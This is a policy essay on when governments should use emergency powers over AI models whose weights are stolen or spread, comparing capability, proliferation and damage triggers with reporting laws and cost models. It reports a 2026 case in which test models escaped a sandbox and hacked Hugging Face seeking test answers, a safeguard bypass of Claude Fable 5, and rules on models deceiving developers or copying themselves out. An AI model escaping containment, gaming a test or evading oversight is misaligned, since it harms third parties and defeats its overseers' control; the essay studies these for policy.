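| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
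| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

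The study identified 38 ways to attack, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The higher security levels are hard to reach because a developer has to defend against all of them.

There seems to be no public, independently checked security rating of each leading laboratory. Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. Her estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old.

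More recent evidence is consistent with this, though it doesn't give a number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats a series of security mistakes at Anthropic as a sign that baseline security is low, and finds no indication that the US government will force companies to improve. In late November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to stop treating security at these companies as a private business decision.

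Engineers working on a standard for SL5 hope to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. They can't go much faster, because a secure data centre needs buildings and hardware designed years in advance. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and protect it from the most capable states.

If that is still true, developers are least able to stop the thieves who are best at hiding a theft, so the thefts that governments hear about will tend to be the clumsy ones.

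### What investigators would have to establish

A government that suspects a theft needs to know whether a copy left the developer's control, who has it, and whether the model is dangerous without its safeguards. Each question requires different evidence, and the government may be able to answer one long before the others.

Proof of a break-in does not establish that someone took a usable copy of the weights. An intruder may have reached the server without taking the file, or taken an encrypted file without the key. The developer's logs usually show what happened, if the developer kept them. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models warns that such information is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of an incident.

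Finding out who has the copy can take much longer. The White House publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya nearly eight months after the attack, and no government has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Microsoft could still repair the flaws in Windows without knowing who they were. Similarly, a government could start repairing software and securing other laboratories before it had identified the thief. Until then, it could not arrest, punish or bargain with anyone, and accusing the wrong state could start a conflict.

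To show that the model is dangerous, testers have to try it with its refusals and filters removed, as a thief would. Ideally they do this before the theft. The EU code requires developers to compare the risks a model poses with its safeguards in place to those it poses when testers draw out its full abilities, and to give the results to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. This deadline is too late for a model still used only inside the company, whose theft would probably matter most. California requires its largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary could be out of date and omit a lot, but officials would at least learn from it that the model exists.

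Investigators can be fairly sure of each of two facts but much less sure of both. If they are 80% sure that a copy of the weights got out and 70% sure that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is only 56%.

### Is the loss of weights reportable if nobody is hurt?

Three sets of rules deal directly with reporting incidents at the most advanced AI developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 covers some of the same companies.

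| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same kind of risk |
| EU code | Applies to companies that signed it | Yes | 5 days |
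| June 2026 order | In force | No | None |

#### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a leading model's weights as such an incident only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means taking the weights out of the developer's systems. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, legislators added the injury condition in late amendments.

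The 24-hour deadline applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. A developer that discovered such a theft could fear an attack the next day and still have no duty under this law to tell anyone.

The condition may go unmet even after someone is hurt. An attacker who uses a stolen model is unlikely to reveal that, so the developer may never learn that an injury resulted from its weights unless someone traces the attack to the model and establishes that the model was stolen.

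California treats deception by a model more strictly. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that tricked its developer and copied itself out could be reportable at once, while the theft of the same weights by a foreign spy would not be.

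It makes sense to limit which incidents must be reported, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and the state does not need a report each time that happens. But requiring an injury also excludes serious cases in which no one has yet been hurt. Legislators could have excluded trivial cases by instead requiring evidence that a copy of the weights had left the developer's systems, or that the model was dangerous.

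The New York law uses the same definition, according to its amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026). It gives developers less time to report, 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat failure.

The version of New York's law that the governor first signed, in December 2025, defined incidents more broadly. An event could count if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists the compromise or release of model weights among the examples, and Mondaq lists unauthorised access to them. After the governor negotiated changes with legislators, the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's wording. The office that will run the system may still add reporting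 requirements, which could restore some of what was removed.

Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, they might not have to report even an injury caused by stolen weights. Open release is not "unauthorized", so it does not count as a loss of weights. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as the release, so the government may get no advance notice.

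#### The European code

The EU code treats the loss of weights as an incident in its own right. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, includes "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious cybersecurity breaches. The wording covers both theft and a model copying itself out. The developer must send a first report within five days of learning, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

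Developers have five days to report stolen weights and ten to report a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if the purpose is to give officials a chance to act, because they may still be able to prevent the next transfer of the weights, while a death cannot be undone. But even in five days, someone with a one-gigabit connection could send out 36 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. In the 15 days California allows, they could send out 108.

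The code's wording applies when the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover a stolen model, which was the target of the breach rather than a cause. That reading seems weak, because signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

A larger weakness is that the code is voluntary. It is one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. But the Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, and does not mention weights. A company that declined to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, could argue that it need not report a theft of weights until harm follows.

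The code also exempts models from its security requirements if they are less capable than a model that anyone can already download. This exemption is close to the marginal-risk test, because developers need not guard weights whose theft would give the thief nothing new.

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report a plan to steal weights, or an attempt that failed early. But American nuclear companies must report attempted thefts within an hour. The EU code might cover a failed attempt if the intruder got far enough to cause a serious breach. It would not cover the invented Kestrel case as it stands in May, when the recruited employee has not yet taken anything.

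The EU code would require the developer to report the June theft within five days of becoming aware of it. California's law would not require a report until someone was hurt, which might not happen until the blackout in October.

#### The June 2026 executive order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* includes protecting American inventions from theft among its aims, but it does not require developers to report a theft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order leaves out the national reporting and disclosure standard that the administration had talked about exploring six months earlier.

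The order could still help the government learn which models are dangerous. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skill, and the director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The tests cover only hacking, so they would not identify a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology.

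The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Developers may have promised more in the voluntary framework that followed, but the administration had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participating companies have agreed to report stolen weights.

### A duty based on the developer's own safety argument

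A list of incidents can omit important ones, as the lists in American state laws do. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition that does not depend on a list. Before releasing a leading model to the public, the developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident.

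The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. To show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, for instance, a developer might claim that it can't help a technically skilled user without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. If such a user then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it, even if the attack failed. Ortega modelled the proposal on the American systems for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which count near misses and early warning signs as well as harm.

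Whether a theft counted would depend on why the developer had thought its model safe:

- If the model simply lacks the dangerous skill, a stolen copy lacks it too. The argument still holds, and there is nothing to report.
- If the developer relied on filters, trained refusals or closing the accounts of abusers, a thief can escape all of these. The argument collapses when the weights leave, before anyone is hurt.

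This distinguishes between thefts in much the same way as the proliferation trigger, which requires both a dangerous capability and spread. It also means the developer has already explained in writing why the model would be dangerous without its safeguards.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, it covers only models that the public can use. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too, and extending the proposal to them seems essential. Second, the developer writes the claims, so a company that wanted fewer reports could make them vague or leave out the assumption that its weights are secure. The agency would need the power to reject a case that omitted this assumption.

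### A report is not an emergency

A reporting duty makes a developer tell the government what has happened. An emergency power lets the government restrict what people do, so using it requires much stronger evidence. A mistaken report wastes a few hours, whereas the June order to Anthropic took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

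A government that receives incident reports does not necessarily have the power to respond to them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and may pass them to the federal government, but does not have to. The federal agencies that could investigate a foreign state or use national emergency powers might therefore hear about an incident late or not at all. The EU has stronger powers over developers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall.

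Ortega's proposal connects the two more closely. After a report, the agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm and would have the authority to investigate the cause. It could then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, which matters because a thief may try the same method elsewhere.

### Why a developer might hide a theft

If reporting a theft could lead to a shutdown, the developer has a reason not to report it. If the theft was secret, the developer may also be the only one besides the thief who knows about it.

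A 2023 case shows how a company can leave a breach unreported to the government without intending to break the law. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach more than a year later. The executives may have been right, but the company judged on its own who the hacker was and whether national security was at stake.

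The incentive can be put roughly in numbers. Let *R* be what reporting costs the developer, including any restrictions that follow. Let *F* be the penalty for hiding the theft, and *q* the chance that the government finds out anyway. A developer that hides the theft and is found out bears both costs. If it cares only about its own losses, it will report when:

*R* < *q*(*R* + *F*)

The penalty therefore has to be larger than *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The table gives the smallest penalty that would work for two invented values of *R*.

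| Cost of reporting | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $900 million | $100 million | $11 million |
| $2 million | $18 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |

New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would be far too low to make a company report if reporting meant losing a major product for several weeks. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue is above $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies also care about their reputations, and managers may fear prosecution. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. But a government probably should not rely on fines alone. It can also reduce what a company loses by reporting and make concealment more difficult.

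#### Making reporting cheaper

Keeping the report separate from the decision to declare an emergency is probably the most useful step. A report would start an inquiry, and the government would need further evidence before restricting the developer. Many of the best responses to a theft, such as repairing software and warning other laboratories, do not require the developer to stop selling anything.

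Governments can also protect companies that report promptly. Signatories to the EU code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". American aviation offers stronger protection, since a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. For AI developers, such protection should cover the report but not any negligence that led to the incident. Otherwise, a company could leave its weights unguarded and avoid the consequences by reporting their spread.

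California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which protects the developer's share price and keeps the thief from learning what investigators know. But the exemptions would also keep the information from software makers and rival laboratories that need to protect themselves, so officials would have to give them the technical details without naming the company.

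A developer may be more willing to report if it gets something in return. Under Nevo's plan, agencies would share what they know about attackers, and government hackers would test important AI systems every quarter and require companies to fix serious problems quickly. A company that suspects a foreign state has broken in could benefit from that help, because it can't investigate a foreign intelligence service by itself.

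#### Making concealment harder

If a developer has to report only what it discovers, it can avoid reporting by not looking very hard. California's rule creates this incentive because its 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is better, but it still depends on the company having facts that support such a belief. Rules could require developers to record every access to the weights and store the records where nobody in the company can alter them.

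Giving outsiders access to AI companies would also raise the chance that a government learns of the spread. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside these companies, as the US government does at large banks and nuclear plants, with real consequences for companies that hide known risks. An examiner who could read the access records could discover a theft without waiting for the company to decide to report it.

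A government could also learn of the spread from employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can pass their reports to the federal government. The law does not require a company to report a theft that has hurt nobody, but an engineer who believed that the loss of the weights created a catastrophic risk might still be able to report it with this protection.

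## Does acting on spread do better than acting on capability or waiting for damage?

When a government learns that someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, it risks using emergency powers over a danger that would never have caused harm, or using them too late to prevent much harm. A capability trigger leads to more needless emergencies, and a damage trigger to more late ones. A proliferation trigger falls between them on both counts, but being in the middle doesn't make it the best choice.

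Two events in 2026 give some idea of the consequences of these mistakes. In June the US government restricted two models because of what it thought they could do. In July another developer's models caused damage before anyone restricted them. Neither event involved known spread of weights, so a proliferation trigger would not have applied to either.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend their systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic what the law firm Mayer Brown calls an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced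 AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export controls on AI models as unprecedented.

The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and led to the worldwide shutdown, which lasted about 18 days. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had not made the letter public either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

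Anthropic explained the reason more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because users could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government has said much less about its reasoning, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was a mistake.

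On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, so they were still affected after the order ended.

#### What the order cost

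The most direct harm was the loss of the models. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the loss of trust will be harder to repair, because foreign governments and companies have learned that access to an American model can disappear overnight. It also notes that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a rule against foreigners can stop a developer's engineers from using their own model.

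They point to several models released in the following days, including GLM-5.2 and a Japanese model that its maker advertised as free from the risk of export controls, and say that none of this was a coincidence. The order may have influenced how companies advertised these models, but it is unlikely to have prompted their development, since nobody trains a model in a few days. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because if a government restricts hosted models too readily, some users will switch to open-weight models, which it cannot withdraw.

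The order also had two of the advantages that supporters of early action hope for. The government acted within three days of the launch, and it could reverse its decision because Anthropic still had the models. If Fable 5 had been giving strangers the hacking skill of Mythos 5, the shutdown would have cut them all off at once.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic argued that treating every narrow bypass as the government had treated this one would essentially halt new releases from all leading developers, because no company knows how to make a model that resists every bypass.

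### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face looking for the answers to the test.

They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) found that they used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. Hugging Face found no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. This was a serious break-in,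 but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the main costs were repairs and investigation.

#### How long it took to identify the attacker

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI gives the following dates:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The models reach the internet |
| 11–13 | They break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing which model carried it out |
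| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same stolen credentials |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

It therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to OpenAI. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports.

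OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to models moving through the company's network but decided not to stop the test. A month before that, another team had seen models reach the internet without permission. Either event might have justified action under a capability trigger, if anyone in government had known about it. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule requires developers to report on their internal models. They think even the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws.

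#### What the government did afterwards

The White House said little more than that it was watching events, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the security of its testing.

On 23 July two other members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that developers would have to report only certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control over a model, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so it might not count. The draft predates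 Hugging Face's announcement of the attack, which may explain the gap.

State governments went further. Fifteen of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August Alabama issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

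California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

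Meanwhile OpenAI had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It could do this because it still had the only known copies of the weights. But being able to shut the model down did little for Hugging Face in the 11 days before OpenAI realised something was wrong.

### Comparing the costs

An invented example helps compare the three triggers. Suppose tests find ten models dangerous. Two of them spread, and attackers would use one of those two to cause a loss of 100. Each emergency also causes a loss of *c*, which includes everything from lost use of a model to lost trust. Acting on capability prevents 90% of the loss from the attack, acting on spread prevents 50%, and acting after the first damage prevents 20%.

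| Trigger | Emergencies | Emergencies that prevent nothing | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10*c* + 10 |
| Proliferation | 2 | 1 | 50 | 2*c* + 50 |
| Damage | 1 | 0 | 80 | *c* + 80 |

Acting on spread does better than acting on capability when 2*c* + 50 < 10*c* + 10, which means *c* is above 5. It does better than waiting for damage when 2*c* + 50 < *c* + 80, which means *c* is below 30. It is therefore the best of the three when *c* is between 5 and 30.

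| Cost of one emergency (*c*) | Capability | Proliferation | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **30** | 54 | 82 |
| 10 | 110 | **70** | 90 |
| 40 | 410 | 130 | **120** |

A government could also decide never to declare an emergency and bear the whole loss of 100. That is a smaller loss than acting on spread would bring once *c* is above 25. The damage trigger is therefore never the best choice in this example, because it beats the proliferation trigger only when *c* is above 30, and by then its total loss is more than 110. Someone who thinks *c* is that high should oppose emergencies altogether and rely on ordinary law.

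The ranking depends on how an emergency's cost compares with the loss it is meant to prevent. A *c* of 5 means the emergency costs a twentieth of that loss. An 18-day shutdown of two models surely costs much less than a twentieth of the loss from a pandemic that kills millions, so acting on capability does better in the example for that kind of danger. The same shutdown might cost more than a twentieth of the damage from a wave of ransomware, in which case acting on spread looks better.

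#### How much can an emergency still prevent after spread?

The 50% figure is probably the most doubtful, because nobody has yet tried to manage an emergency of this kind. Let *s* be the percentage of the loss that the government can avert after spread. If everything else stays the same, the proliferation trigger is the cheapest of the three when:

(90 − *s*)/8 < *c* < *s* − 20

| Loss averted after spread (*s*) | Proliferation trigger is cheapest when *c* is between |
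|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 and 50 |
| 50% | 5 and 30 |
| 40% | 6.25 and 20 |
| 30% | 7.5 and 10 |
| 20% | never cheapest |

The range disappears when *s* falls to about 28%. For hacking, *s* might be well above that if the government quickly repaired the most important software. For a model that can design a virus no screening would recognise, *s* might be lower, and the proliferation trigger would then never be the best of the three. A biological danger therefore favours a capability trigger both because the possible loss is very large and because the government can do little once the weights are out.

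#### Harm from models that never spread

The example also assumes that the eight models whose weights stay with their developers do no harm. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this is too optimistic. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests.

Suppose that one of the eight causes a loss of 40 while its developer still has the only copy. A capability trigger averts 90% of this, which leaves 4. A proliferation trigger never applies to that model, so the full 40 remains. The totals become 10*c* + 14 for the capability trigger and 2*c* + 90 for the proliferation trigger, so acting on capability now has the lower total whenever *c* is below 9.5, instead of 5. A loss of 40 would be far worse than what happened in July, when Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before it did anything catastrophic. But if hosted models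 become better at avoiding detection, a trigger that depends on where the weights are will miss more of the danger.

### Is spread a clearer fact than capability?

One argument for a proliferation trigger is that people can agree on whether weights have spread, but not on whether a model is dangerous. The events of June are good evidence that they disagree about danger. The government and Anthropic apparently read the same Amazon report, but the government saw a reason to restrict two models while Anthropic saw routine defensive work.

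The first half holds for open release but not for theft, which may go unnoticed for months. Even an undisputed theft meets the trigger only if the model has a dangerous capability, so the argument about capability still has to be settled. If nobody has tested the model properly beforehand, that argument has to happen in the days after the theft, when there is least time for it.

The government and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The dispute in June was about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability away from ordinary users. But if the government had been responding to stolen weights, that dispute would hardly have mattered, because a thief could have bypassed the safeguards. The government would only have needed to know what the model could do without them.

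Requiring evidence of both dangerous capability and spread makes needless emergencies less likely, because a capability trigger would also allow every emergency that a proliferation trigger allows. It also makes missed emergencies more likely. Suppose testers recognise 80% of dangerous models and governments find out about half of all thefts. If the two are independent, a government could act on 80% of stolen dangerous models under a capability trigger, but only 40% under a proliferation trigger.

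Damage can also be an unclear trigger, because a government may know that something has gone wrong long before it learns whom to restrict. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whether this was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. If officials had responded to the attack with an immediate ban, they would have restricted the wrong models, including the one that Hugging Face was using to investigate.

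### Acting before anything has spread

Barnett makes the most far-reaching case for early action. He thinks governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Comparing *c* with the possible loss supports his view if that loss is enormous, because *c* is then relatively small.

It also assumes that an emergency costs the same whenever it happens, which biases the comparison somewhat against early action. A government that acts on capability could simply require better security and delay the release. Suppose this costs 1 for each model, while an emergency after spread costs 10. Acting on capability then costs 10 + 10 = 20, compared with 20 + 50 = 70 for acting on spread. Even if the cheaper measures averted only half of the loss, the total would be 60.

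Anthropic supports a more limited kind of early action. In its statement objecting to the June order, it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that only days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed compulsory testing before release, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines.

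Blocking a model before launch should be less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards, because no customers depend on it yet. It would also stop an open release before the weights spread, at least where the government can compel the developer. But it would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. To cover such models, the government would need some power over what developers do with them internally.

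The number of needless emergencies is still a problem. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Their draft criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first.

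If a scale like this reduced the number of emergencies in the example from ten to four, and the one truly harmful model was still among them, the total for acting on capability would be 4*c* + 10. That is lower than the total for acting on spread until *c* reaches 20, so better measurement could remove much of the advantage of acting on spread. A government would want its own testers to apply the scale, because the companies drafting it also sell the models.

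### Waiting, and preparing for the harm

Sacks objects to early restrictions because other countries won't follow American rules. In the example, acting on capability averts 90% of the loss, which is plausible only if the government can restrict the developer. The United States could shut down Fable 5 in an evening, but it had almost no way to prevent the release of Kimi K3. If the most dangerous models come from abroad, a capability trigger may mainly burden the United States and prevent little of the harm.

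Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different argument for restraint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their argument mainly supports steady preparation, but it also weakens the case for declaring an emergency early.

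Suppose that hospitals, power companies and software makers prepare so well that the loss in the example falls from 100 to 40. If each trigger averts the same percentages as before, the totals become 10*c* + 4, 2*c* + 20 and *c* + 32. Acting on spread now has the lowest total of the three triggers when *c* is between 2 and 12, but once *c* is above 10, declaring no emergency is better. Good preparation also protects people from models nobody has tested and thefts nobody has noticed, which neither of the earlier triggers can do. These totals leave out the cost of preparing.

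Waiting also lets people learn from actual harm. A Just Security article on cyber operations describes the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents as warning shots that exposed problems "in a bounded way". According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring and delaying the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI thought Astra might be the first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It made these changes without an emergency order, though under a good deal of public pressure.

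CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, also calls the attack a warning shot but concludes that governments should act on such warnings before something worse happens. It cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. People who wait for visible harm may therefore see only a small and unrepresentative sample of incidents.

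More importantly, the first harm may not be small. An attack on one company's servers leaves everyone else time to repair theirs, but the first misuse of a model that helps to make a contagious virus could be catastrophic. The damage trigger also requires a government that can act quickly once the need for action has been proved, and the most forceful response after July was a lawsuit four months later.

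### Acting when weights are about to leave

The best argument for a proliferation trigger is that it leaves developers alone while they can still correct their mistakes. Anthropic could change Fable 5's filters in June, and OpenAI could deactivate its research model in July. A government that reserves emergency powers for cases where developers can no longer do this will use them rarely, so the public will not learn to ignore them. The argument seems most convincing for hacking, where mistaken shutdowns take useful tools from defenders and patching software can still prevent much of the harm after a model is stolen.

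The case for acting on spread is stronger if the government acts on a warning, before the weights are stolen, when keeping them contained still has quasi-option value. Suppose it gets a warning before each of the two thefts, plus two false warnings, and that acting on a warning averts 80% of the loss. The total is then 4*c* + 20, which is lower than the total for acting on capability when *c* is above about 1.7, and lower than the total for acting only after the weights have gone when *c* is below 15, so the two additional false alarms are worth accepting over much of the range.

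But the result depends on the quality of the warnings. If both true warnings fail to arrive and the government acts on the two false ones, it still has to declare two more emergencies after the thefts, and the total rises to 4*c* + 50. The proliferation trigger then has the lowest total of the three only when *c* is between about 7 and 10.

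## How could the trigger be worded, and which cases would it catch?

A proliferation trigger works best if it fires early and rarely, and both depend on how a legislature words it. No published proposal seems to contain quite this rule, so the wording below is a suggestion, and its numbers could change.

The simplest wording would let a government use emergency powers whenever an AI model's weights leave their developer's control. Each of the five elements below fixes a different problem with that wording.

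### Building the definition

#### A dangerous capability, measured without safeguards

The simplest wording would cover every open release of model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000. Few of those could help anyone attack a power grid, so the trigger has to require that the model have a dangerous capability.

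Testers should switch off a model's safeguards before measuring its dangerous capabilities, because a thief can remove those safeguards. A test of Claude Fable 5 as customers use it might find little danger, while a thief with its weights could get something close to the hacking skill of Mythos 5. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards (protections around a model, such as filters). In a full test, testers would also fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals.

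A model's danger also depends on who has it. Zhang describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He notes that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The greatest worry with such a model is theft by one of those states, while for a model that helps amateurs it is that anyone can download it.

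A reassuring test result should not be enough to rule out the trigger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The rule could allow other evidence, such as what the developer's previous model could do. After a theft, testers can also examine the developer's own copy.

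#### Control that the developer has lost, or will lose by a known date

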